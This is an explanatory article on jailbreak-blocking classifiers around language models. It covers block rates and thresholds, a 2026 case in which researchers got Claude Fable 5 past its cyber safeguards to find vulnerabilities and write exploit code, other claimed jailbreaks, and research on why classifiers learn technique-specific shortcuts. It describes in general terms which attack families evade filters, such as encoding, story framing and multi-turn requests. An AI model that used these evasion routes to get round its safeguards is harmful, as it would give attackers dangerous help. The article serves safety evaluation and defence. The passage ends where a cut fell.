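# Why classifier safeguards against jailbreaks are technique-specific

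## What does a classifier safeguard do, and what does its block rate measure?

A classifier safeguard is an automated filter that an AI developer places around a large language model to keep harmful requests from getting harmful answers. It scores each request, each answer, or both, and blocks whatever scores above a chosen level. Developers use these filters mostly in fields where a detailed answer could help someone do serious damage, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. They exist largely because of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards.

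Developers usually report how well such a filter works as a block rate, the share of attacks it stops. This rate depends on the attacks used in the test as well as on the filter, because the same filter can stop almost every jailbreak of one kind and miss most of another.

### Refusing and filtering

The older way to keep a model from giving harmful answers is to train the model itself to refuse. The same network must then interpret the request, decide whether to help and write the reply, so a prompt that disrupts the interpretation can also disrupt the decision. Refusal training alone can do poorly against deliberate attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model from the AI company Anthropic stopped 14% of a set of jailbreak attempts on its own and 95% with classifiers added.

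A classifier performs a single task and outputs a score, so the developer can retrain or replace it without changing the main model, and can make it stricter by lowering the score at which it blocks. It supplements refusal training. Anthropic runs its classifiers alongside model safety training, access controls and offline monitoring, so an attacker needs a prompt that passes the classifiers and still gets the model to comply.

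Classifiers differ in what they take as input:

- An input classifier scores the user's prompt.
- An output classifier scores the model's answer. The one that Sharma and colleagues built produces a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts the answer off as soon as the score goes too high.
- An exchange classifier scores the answer together with the request that led to it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, adopted this design because some answers look innocent until one reads the question.
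- An activation probe is a very small classifier that works on the guarded model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes anyway while processing text. The extra cost is close to zero.

Developers also chain classifiers together. In the system Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, and the two outputs are combined to reach a verdict. A false alarm from the probe then uses some computing time, but the user never notices it.

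### From a score to a block

The simplest probe shows the mechanism. Write ψ for the list of activations at some point in the text. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function σ:

s = σ(w · ψ + b)

The weights w and the constant b come from training on examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. The developer then picks a threshold τ, and the system blocks when s > τ. Larger classifiers compute s with a language model instead of a weighted sum, but they still compare it with τ.

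Four rates describe how well a classifier safeguard works. The block rate is the share of attempts, from a stated set of attacks, that the classifier stops. The miss rate, or residual failure rate, is one minus the block rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that end in a harmful answer. It is usually lower than the miss rate, because the model may still refuse or give a useless answer after a miss.

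That last condition matters because many jailbreaks reduce the model's performance. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on very hard science questions. It normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks that break up the request and disguise the output.

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 attacks and 100,000 harmless requests through one classifier and records what happens at three thresholds. The numbers are invented:

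| | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks blocked | 980 | 950 | 880 |
| Attacks missed | 20 | 50 | 120 |
| Attacks ending in a harmful answer | 8 | 20 | 48 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 2,000 | 500 | 100 |
| **Block rate** | 98% | 95% | 88% |
| **Miss rate** | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| **Attack success rate** | 0.8% | 2% | 4.8% |
| **False positive rate** | 2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

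In the middle column, 50 attacks pass the classifier. If the model refuses 20 of them and gives vague or garbled answers to another 10, the remaining 20 get harmful answers. A developer could truthfully report either a 5% miss rate or a 2% attack success rate for the same system.

Moving from the middle column to the left catches 30 more attacks and blocks 1,500 more harmless requests. No threshold improves both numbers, so developers have to decide how to weigh missed attacks against blocked harmless requests. In their main comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Sharma and colleagues capped false positives and chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those caps.

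*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) instead weights each type of error and minimises the weighted total. False positives on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, misses have a weight of 5, and false positives on "hard negatives" (harmless security questions that resemble attacks) have a weight of 2. Without the hard negatives, the three columns above total 1.10, 0.50 and 0.65, so minimising the total means choosing the middle threshold, which has a block rate of 95%. For the same classifier, a 0.1% cap on false positives means choosing the right-hand column, which has a block rate of 88%.

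Some developers deliberately accept many false positives. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the return of one of its Claude models to public use, describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through. In an extreme case, an early prototype that Sharma and colleagues tuned for robustness refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for anyone to deploy it. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but it was a different classifier with different training data, so the difference isn't due only to the threshold.

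Retraining a classifier can improve the trade-off between blocking harmful content and allowing legitimate use, while changing its threshold only selects a point on that trade-off. When Fable 5's biology classifier blocked too much legitimate work, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its training data to exempt benign uses in detail, retrained it, and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful content.

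### Which attacks?

In symbols, the block rate is a conditional probability:

block rate = P(block | attack drawn from D) = P(s > τ | attack drawn from D)

D is the set of attacks in the test, along with how often each kind appears. The block rate has no meaning unless D is specified. "The classifier blocks 95% of attacks" leaves out which attacks were tested, just as "the drug cures 95% of patients" leaves out which disease the patients had.

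Kramár and colleagues show how much the miss rate depends on D. They ran the same classifiers, with thresholds already fixed, on several test sets of cyber-related prompts. The probe they selected for further study missed 2.4% of attacks built with published jailbreaks, 8.6% of short plain requests for help with an attack, 26% of conversations that turned malicious over several turns, and 42% of requests that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Any of these figures could accurately be reported as "the miss rate". The false positive rate similarly depends on the harmless test set, H. For this probe it was 0.7% on ordinary coding requests and 11% on long harmless conversations about security.

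The block rate also depends on the mix of attacks in D, even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose a classifier blocks 99.5% of attacks of kind A and 10% of attacks of kind B. Its block rate is 98.6% on a test set with 99 A's for every B, and about 55% on an even mix. An attacker who has noticed the difference sends only B, and then the block rate is 10%.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make a parallel argument about attack success rates. They treat such a rate as an estimate of a quantity that is defined only once the tester specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacks pursue and under what conditions they run. Their main example is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The higher-scoring method counted as successful if one response picked from 392 was harmful,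 while the other method was given a single response. A goal with a 1% chance of success on each independent try succeeds at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the gap is weak evidence of which method is stronger.

They also checked what the "harmful" prompts in one widely used style of test asked for. Of ten prompts in a category meant to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities, they judged one to be a clear violation, seven borderline and two plainly fine. If D includes prompts like the last two, a classifier that correctly lets them through is scored as having missed them.

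### Prompt, technique, category

A developer's announcement that its classifier now blocks a jailbreak could mean any of three things, which vary widely in scope.

It could mean that the classifier blocks a known prompt. D then contains one text and perhaps slightly edited versions of it. A list of banned strings could do much of this blocking.

It could mean that the classifier blocks a known technique, which is one way of constructing a jailbreak. D now contains every prompt that someone could build that way, whatever the underlying request. This is harder, but a tester can measure it by generating many variants and counting how many the classifier blocks. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for Fable 5's retrained classifier is this kind of block rate, since it covers the specific technique in one outside report.

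It could also mean that the classifier blocks a category of harm however anyone requests it. Anthropic states an aim of this kind for Fable 5. It sorts cyber-related requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual uses, low-risk dual uses and benign uses, and intends the classifiers to block all prohibited requests, including those for ransomware or the sabotage of power or water systems. Because the definition depends only on what the user is seeking, it covers every technique and every framing. Framing here means the purpose, genre, style or language of a request whose words are not encoded.

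Nobody can draw a fair sample from that last D, because it includes techniques that nobody has invented yet. An average would be the wrong number anyway. Attackers look for whatever works, so if D_t stands for the attacks that use technique t, the quantity that matters for a category of harm is closer to

min over t of P(block | attack drawn from D_t)

which is the block rate on the classifier's worst technique. Testing can reveal that this minimum is low, by finding a bad t. It can't establish that the minimum is high, although a long and well-paid search that turns up nothing is decent evidence. Coverage is the term for the range of techniques and framings on which a classifier keeps a high block rate. It usually makes sense to think about coverage in terms of technique families, groups of techniques that rely on the same weakness, such as encoding the request or spreading it over many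 turns.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak gets the model to comply with most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues describe a universal jailbreak as turning the model into a version without safeguards. They are most concerned with this kind because making a weapon takes many steps. Someone without expertise needs reliable, detailed help with nearly all of them and can't tell when an answer is wrong.

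Testers have to turn "most requests" into a number. Sharma and colleagues set ten questions and paid people to find a single method that would get answers to all ten, each with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model gives. Anthropic also defines a grade below the narrow harmful jailbreak, called the minor jailbreak, which gets answers only to requests in the safety margin or to some ambiguous requests just beyond it.

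A universal jailbreak is one technique that can get a model to help with many kinds of harm, so blocking it does not show that a classifier has wide coverage, meaning that it stops many techniques. A developer that trains a classifier on a universal jailbreak and blocks it 99% of the time has addressed a very serious vulnerability but still doesn't know the block rate for any other technique.

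## What happened when a classifier was trained against one reported jailbreak?

Anthropic's 99% figure for Fable 5 comes from an unusually public case. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon got past the model's safeguards, the US government put export controls on the model, and Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported technique before the model returned. This jailbreak was far from universal. People disagree about how much it mattered and how many other jailbreaks worked.

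### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

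SC Media described the cybersecurity safeguards as an activation probe chained to a classifier that made the final decision. When the classifier blocked a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. At launch, Anthropic claimed that the safeguards activated in less than 5% of sessions on average and that over 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

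On 12 June the government imposed export controls on both models. By Anthropic's account, officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers described a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order required Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

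A senior administration official instead attributed the controls to how Anthropic had responded to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The two accounts could both be true, since the Amazon report could have raised the issue and Anthropic's response could have made it worse.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, with the new classifier in place.

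### What the technique obtained

The Amazon researchers used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Those that could identify the same vulnerabilities included Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested on the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5 from its smallest and cheapest line, could produce the same demonstration.

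This is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave an attacker little that other tools couldn't. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had said how many attempts each model had and how much help it got, because the task is much easier when someone points the model to the right piece of code than when it has to search for it.

It is weaker evidence about the technique itself, because testing the technique on a task that Haiku 4.5 can do doesn't show whether the same prompting would also unlock tasks that only Fable 5 can do. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any capabilities unique to its Mythos-level models, but it doesn't report trying the technique on harder targets. Anthropic may well have done so during those two weeks.

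### Reading the 99% figure

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the specific technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, which means a miss rate below 1%. It adds that in a very small fraction of cases the model may provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. That second claim implies an attack success rate of about zero, but it depends on a judgement of what would help an attacker, and Anthropic doesn't say who made that judgement or by what standard.

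Several other things are missing from the announcement:

- **The number of trials.** Two hundred trials and two hundred thousand can both give "over 99%", with very different margins of error.
- **How Anthropic chose the variants.** If testers kept the wording and changed only the code under examination, 99% is what one would hope for. If skilled people rewrote the prompts to get around the new classifier, it's impressive. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it kept the test prompts out of the training data.
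- **The old classifier's block rate on the same prompts.** The technique worked at least sometimes before the retraining, but there is no figure for how often.
- **A block rate for any other technique.**

The last omission matters most because Anthropic's description leaves the classifier's scope unclear. The company says it trained the classifier to block "the behavior described in the report", but gives a success rate for "the specific technique". A classifier could score over 99% on that test by learning to recognise either attempts to find vulnerabilities or just the wording and structure of the Amazon prompts. In the first case, it would also stop other techniques with the same aim, but in the second it might stop nothing else.

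One indirect clue is that, according to Anthropic, the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The classifier may have learned something broad, since finding bugs and finding vulnerabilities involve much the same work. Or the Amazon prompts may have looked like ordinary coding requests, in which case even a narrow classifier would have trouble telling them apart. It's hard to choose between these explanations without a number for the increase or a test on other techniques.

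The 99% figure is Anthropic's own. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Some press coverage, including *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), presents the phrase as CAISI's own description, but it comes from Anthropic's post. CAISI doesn't appear to have published an account of its tests.

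The praise also covers the safeguards that the Amazon researchers had already bypassed. It could still be deserved, because even a system that is very hard to break can have a weakness. But since the praise applies equally to the old and new safeguards, it doesn't show what the new classifier added.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seems to have come closest to an official statement. He wrote in a post, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The post confirms that officials reviewed the model but doesn't include a block rate.

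### The safety margin and the "minor" label

Anthropic made the safety margin for Fable 5 much larger than at any earlier launch. This margin is the range of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. It accepted that users would find the extra refusals frustrating.

The margin helps against ordinary classifier errors and also against some jailbreaks. Suppose that a classifier blocks every request scoring above 0.3, and that a jailbreak works by lowering the score. The scores below are made up:

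| Request | No jailbreak | Minor jailbreak | Narrow harmful jailbreak | Universal jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probably harmless (in the margin) | 0.40, blocked | 0.20, passes | 0.40, blocked | 0.05, passes |
| Ambiguous | 0.60, blocked | 0.40, blocked | 0.60, blocked | 0.10, passes |
| Harmful request A | 0.90, blocked | 0.70, blocked | 0.20, passes | 0.15, passes |
| Harmful request B | 0.95, blocked | 0.75, blocked | 0.95, blocked | 0.20, passes |

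The minor jailbreak lowers every score by 0.2, which unblocks only the probably harmless request. If the developer had set the threshold at 0.5, with no margin, the same jailbreak would also have unblocked the ambiguous request. The margin doesn't help against the universal jailbreak, which brings every score close to zero. A technique that hides what the user is asking for could have this effect, and the developer would then have to lower the threshold so far that the classifier blocked nearly everything.

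Anthropic considers narrow harmful jailbreaks typically low to moderate in severity, because their narrowness limits the attacker. It classed the Amazon technique as minor, along with every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June. Its reasons were that the technique reached a behaviour the safeguards block only as a precaution, that this behaviour was routine work for people who defend software, and that weaker models could do it too.

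This is reasonable, but it fits the exploit demonstration less well than the other outputs. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories. It classes finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as "low-risk dual use", which overlaps heavily with the safety margin, and exploit development as "high-risk dual use", which it aims to block. So the exploit demonstration in the Amazon report appears to belong to a more serious category than the rest.

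Anthropic's definition of a minor jailbreak could cover this one, since it allows some intrusion into ambiguous behaviour beyond the margin. An exploit that Haiku 4.5 can write also seems unlikely to be very dangerous. The "minor" label depends on whether one grades a jailbreak by the kind of request it unlocks or by what an attacker gains from it. Anthropic mostly grades by the attacker's gain, and its draft severity scale assigns the lowest level when that gain is zero.

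Severity is a separate matter from coverage, and to find out about coverage someone has to try other techniques.

### Other claimed jailbreaks

Two outside parties said in June that they had got past Fable 5's safeguards by other means. Both tested them before the new classifier existed.

The first was an anonymous jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator, who claimed success shortly after launch. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Pliny had posted screenshots of answers on topics including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, as well as what was supposedly the model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).

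Anthropic replied that this wasn't a jailbreak of its safety systems. Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, and the classifiers run separately from the model's refusals. Anthropic said Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It had also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to generate dangerous content. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't try to stop users from extracting them.

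If this is right, Pliny showed that the model can be made to answer requests it would normally refuse, but not that the classifiers missed anything they were supposed to block. The outputs from another model could even be a sign that the classifiers worked, because Opus 4.8 answers when they trigger, but this is a guess, since SecurityWeek doesn't say which model produced them. But Anthropic was judging a claim against its own product, and SecurityWeek reports no independent test. Anthropic's review of usage also depends on its ability to detect misuse, and its monitoring tools might miss a technique that gets past the classifiers.

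The second claim came from 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks and keeps a catalogue of them. Hall (2026) reported in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 jailbreaks from the catalogue worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. 0DIN also offers companies a tool for scanning models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that known jailbreaks still work.

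If the count is accurate, at least 11 already known jailbreaks worked on the launch version of Fable 5, and the Amazon researchers' technique was not an isolated hole. That's a significant finding, but Hall leaves out most of what one would need to interpret it:

- He doesn't give the size of the catalogue, so there is no success rate. The catalogue presumably has at least 130 entries, since that many worked on Opus 4.7. If 0DIN tried all of them on Fable 5, at most 8.5% worked. With 2,000 entries it would be 0.55%.
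- He doesn't say what the jailbreaks obtained. Many could be minor, or concern topics that Fable 5's classifiers don't cover.
- He doesn't say whether 0DIN checked which model had answered. A request that Fable 5's classifiers blocked would have gone to Opus 4.8, on which 91 of the jailbreaks worked.

The drop from 130 to 91 to 11 probably reflects real progress, and Hall credits Anthropic for it. But Fable 5 had both newer safety training and stronger classifiers, and these counts don't show how much each contributed. The suspension also cut 0DIN's testing short, and Hall expected the count of 11 to rise when access returned.

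Hall's account of the suspension also differs from Anthropic's. He says Pliny's jailbreak brought the model to regulators' attention, while Anthropic says the Amazon report did. Anthropic worked with the government on that report for two weeks, so it was in a better position to know.

Testing the same 11 jailbreaks against the July classifier would be useful. If it stopped most of them, that would suggest that training against the Amazon technique had improved coverage more generally. If they all still worked, the improvement was probably specific to that technique. Hall's post has no results for the new classifier because it dates from 16 June, two weeks before that classifier went into use.

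### Since July

Most of the later news is about false positives, which have fallen a lot. It's less clear how much of the drop comes from better classifiers.

In August Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier, which is separate from the cyber classifier it retrained in June. At launch the biology classifier had blocked almost all biology queries. In Anthropic's testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic gave no miss rate for either version.

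Claude Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that Fable 5.1's safeguards have a wider safety margin because the model has stronger cyber capabilities. It also says that they cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more readily than Claude Opus 5's. A wider margin would normally cause more false positives, but the classifiers may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or Anthropic may have shortened the list of things they should block.

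Anthropic did shorten the list by letting all users look for vulnerabilities in source code with Fable 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% reduction in false positives, which the company attributes partly to allowing the model to find vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Some of the reduction therefore comes from a change of policy. Because of that change, much of what the Amazon researchers needed a jailbreak to get in June was probably available to any user by September, although the exploit demonstration would still be blocked.

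The reduction continued with Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. These figures count both correct and mistaken blocks, so the drop could come from fewer false alarms or from more missed harmful requests. Reading it as an improvement depends on Anthropic's statement that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, which a count of blocks can't confirm.

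There is less public evidence on robustness. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic invited researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of the model through HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of security flaws. The results would help a lot in judging whether the classifier stops other techniques, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any.

Anthropic commissioned tests of Fable 5.1 from two outside organisations, along with automated testing by the AI security company Gray Swan. It reported no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak, the top grade on its draft scale, which doesn't rule out less severe ones. In June it had said that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Neither statement gives the share of jailbreak attempts that were blocked.

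Anthropic has also added a way to catch misuse that its other tools miss. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds a short instruction to each conversation right after Claude answers. The instruction has Claude assess whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at the conversation. This takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation. Since the assessment happens after the answer, it supplements the classifiers that block requests.

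On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The detection rates are measured against the stronger classifier's flags, so they don't account for harmful conversations that both methods missed.

Zhang and colleagues also report that, since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. This weakens the argument from the review of usage in June, because at least some misuse was getting past Anthropic's existing detection methods. Anthropic could still have been right about Pliny, since the misuse may have been of a different kind or on a different Claude model.

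## Why does a classifier learn the attack it was shown and miss others?

A classifier learns from examples its developer has labelled, not from a definition of harm. Training adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels, so any feature that improves the match gains weight, even if it has nothing to do with harm. If every attack in the training data uses one technique, all the attacks share features of that technique, such as an odd layout or a kind of encoding. Those features predict the label better than harmful content does, because innocent questions about chemistry or computer security also mention dangerous things. Researchers call such features shortcuts.

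### A toy classifier

Consider a classifier with two features. The mark m is 1 if a request carries the traces of the known technique, and 0 otherwise. The content c is 1 if the request deals with dangerous subject matter. The score has the same form as a probe's:

s = σ(w₁m + w₂c + b)

The invented training set has 1,000 attacks, all with m = 1 and c = 1, and 1,000 harmless requests without the mark. Of the harmless requests, 200 are chemistry or security questions, so they have c = 1.

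Training starts with all weights at zero, so every request scores 0.5. Each example then changes the weight of every feature it has by its label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) minus its score. The 1,000 attacks each add 0.5 to both the mark's weight and the content weight, which adds 500 to each. The 200 innocent questions subtract 100 from the content weight, so after one step it is 400, while the mark's weight is 500. The gap then widens because the attacks raise both weights by less and less as their scores approach 1, while the innocent questions keep lowering the content weight.

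Suppose training stops with a weight of 8 on the mark, 1 on the content and b = −4. A known attack totals 8 + 1 − 4 = +5, which σ turns into a score of 0.993. A harmful request without the mark totals 1 − 4 = −3, for a score of 0.047. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier blocks the first and passes the second. It still makes no mistakes on its training data, so the developer couldn't detect this failure from the training results.

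The developer can break the link between mark and harm by adding two kinds of example: harmful requests without the mark, and harmless requests with it. Under the current weights, each new harmful request scores 0.047 when it should score 1, so it pushes the content weight up by 0.953. Each harmless request with the mark scores 0.982 when it should score 0, so it pushes the mark's weight down by 0.982. After retraining, the weights might be 1 on the mark and 7 on the content, with b = −5:

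| Request | Before retraining | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known attack (m = 1, c = 1) | +5, score 0.993, blocked | +3, score 0.953, blocked |
| Harmful, no mark (m = 0, c = 1) | −3, score 0.047, passes | +2, score 0.881, blocked |
| Harmless, with mark (m = 1, c = 0) | +4, score 0.982, blocked | −4, score 0.018, passes |
| Harmless, no mark (m = 0, c = 0) | −4, score 0.018, passes | −5, score 0.007, passes |

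The developer needs both kinds. With only the harmless marked requests, the classifier could fit all its data by flagging a request only when it has both the mark and harmful content (for instance, with weights of 6 and 6 and b = −9). It would still pass a harmful request that lacked the mark.

Retraining also makes the classifier block harmless questions. An innocent chemistry question has m = 0 and c = 1, the same values as a harmful request without the mark, so the retrained classifier blocks both. To tell them apart, it needs a third feature, such as whether the answer would help a person cause damage, which is much harder to learn than a mark.

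Retraining also doesn't help against a technique that hides the subject matter and leaves none of the known marks. Such a request has m = 0 and c = 0, and retraining lowers its score from 0.018 to 0.007. This is an orthogonal attack, meaning it comes from a technique family that shares no telltale features with the attacks in the training data.

### Shortcuts in real classifiers

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, looked for shortcuts in activation probes. They trained each probe on one public set of harmful requests and one of harmless requests, using the activations of seven open models. On held-out examples from the same sets, accuracy was about 99% or higher. On two other public sets of harmful requests, the best probe caught 43% and the worst caught none. None of these requests used a jailbreak, so disguise can't explain the drop.

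To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in the requests with harmless ones while keeping the grammar. The probes they tested still flagged 63% to 92% of the resulting sentences. When GPT-4o also changed the form of some of these sentences, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100% of the reworded versions. The probes also responded to vocabulary, flagging 40% to 80% of a set of innocent questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

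This is strong evidence of shortcuts, but the training data encouraged them. Each probe was trained on at most 500 examples per class, and each class came from a single source, so a probe could predict the label from the source's style. Developers of production classifiers use far more varied data.

More varied training data seems to help, though a gap remains. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) pooled 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. They included jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, harmless text and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an AI system reads, such as an email. Fomin held back one whole dataset at a time for testing and trained on the rest, whereas the usual test holds back a random part of the pool.

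He measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For probes on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, AUC was 0.996 on the usual test and 0.912 on held-out datasets. Across four models, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

Part of the reason may be that the datasets are easy to recognise. Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier that recognised one of them could label its prompts correctly. But this can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell on mixed datasets, including from 94.5% to 69.1% on one that was half malicious and half harmless.

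Fomin also looked for individual shortcut features. He counted a feature as a shortcut if removing any one dataset from training at least halved the feature's weight in the classifier. By this standard, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama were shortcuts, and 44% on Google's Gemma-3-27B. The share ranges from 14% to 56% depending on the cut-off.

Deleting the 14 shortcut features on Llama changed AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. He also tried seven standard remedies, and the best gained 0.7 points.

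Fomin tried to remedy this by removing from the activations the directions that best identified the datasets. The remedy failed, as detection improved by 21 points on one held-out dataset but got 34 points worse on another. Some of the information that identifies a dataset seems to also help identify an attack. The toy classifier leaves out this overlap, because its mark and its content are separate features and training can reduce the weight on one without losing the other.

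Researchers had already found a similar problem in image classifiers. An attacker alters a picture slightly to make the classifier get it wrong, and the usual defence is adversarial training, or training on pictures altered in that way. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, noted that such defences usually target one type of alteration, give no guarantee against others and sometimes make the classifier more vulnerable to them. They proved that, in a simple statistical setting, there must be a trade-off between robustness to different types. When they trained a classifier of handwritten digits against three types at once, it got only 50% of attacked images right, partly because of a known flaw in that kind of training.

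*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) similarly reports that training image classifiers against adversarial warping sometimes made them less robust to other alterations. But the choice of training examples can make a large difference. In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (2020), adversarial training made classifiers worse at handling natural distortions, while training on certain natural distortions, including partly covered images, improved robustness to both unseen distortions and adversarial ones.

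### Do different jailbreaks have anything in common?

If all jailbreaks worked the same way inside a model, a classifier trained on a few of them could learn that common mechanism and catch the rest. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this idea. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts. They ran these on five open models and had an automated grader judge which succeeded. Then they trained probes to predict success from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything.

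When the training data included every method, the probes were over 80% accurate on three of the models and at least 70% on the other two. Guessing would get 50%, because the researchers balanced successes and failures. They then held out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. Mean accuracy on the held-out method was typically below 70%, and many individual probes did worse than guessing. The probes transferred better only on a Mistral model with no safety fine-tuning.

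An earlier version of the study, by Kirch, Field and Casper under the same title, has exact figures for one model, Gemma-7B-IT:

| Probe | Methods in the training data | Held-out methods (mean) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 93% | 64% |
| Small neural network | 87% | 59% |

Each held-out method had only 62 to 202 test prompts, so the result for any one method is rough. But the means leave little doubt that most of what the probes learned was specific to the methods in their training data. The activations also clustered by attack method, which is consistent with each method leaving its own traces.

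These probes predict whether a jailbreak will succeed, while a classifier safeguard looks for harm. The same 300 requests appear under every method, in both successful and failed attempts, so harmful content can't do much to predict success. A safeguard could use that content, which all the methods have in common. The study therefore gives more support to the idea that jailbreaks work in different ways than to the idea that a safeguard must miss unfamiliar ones. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may have been too simple to find a universal feature, if one exists.

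### A limit on how bad the error can get

The general problem of training on one kind of data and working on another has a well-known piece of theory. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use the example of a spam filter trained on some people's email and then given to a new user. They call the training data the source domain S and the new data the target domain T. For any classifier h of a given type, they proved that

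ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

The terms have these meanings:

- ε_T(h) is the share of cases in the target domain that h gets wrong.
- ε_S(h) is the share that h gets wrong in the source domain.
- d(S, T) is the divergence between the domains. Take any two classifiers of the given type and compare how often they disagree with each other on S and on T. The divergence is twice the largest difference that any pair can produce.
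- λ is the lowest total error, adding S and T together, that any single classifier of this type could achieve. Training on S alone can't remove it.

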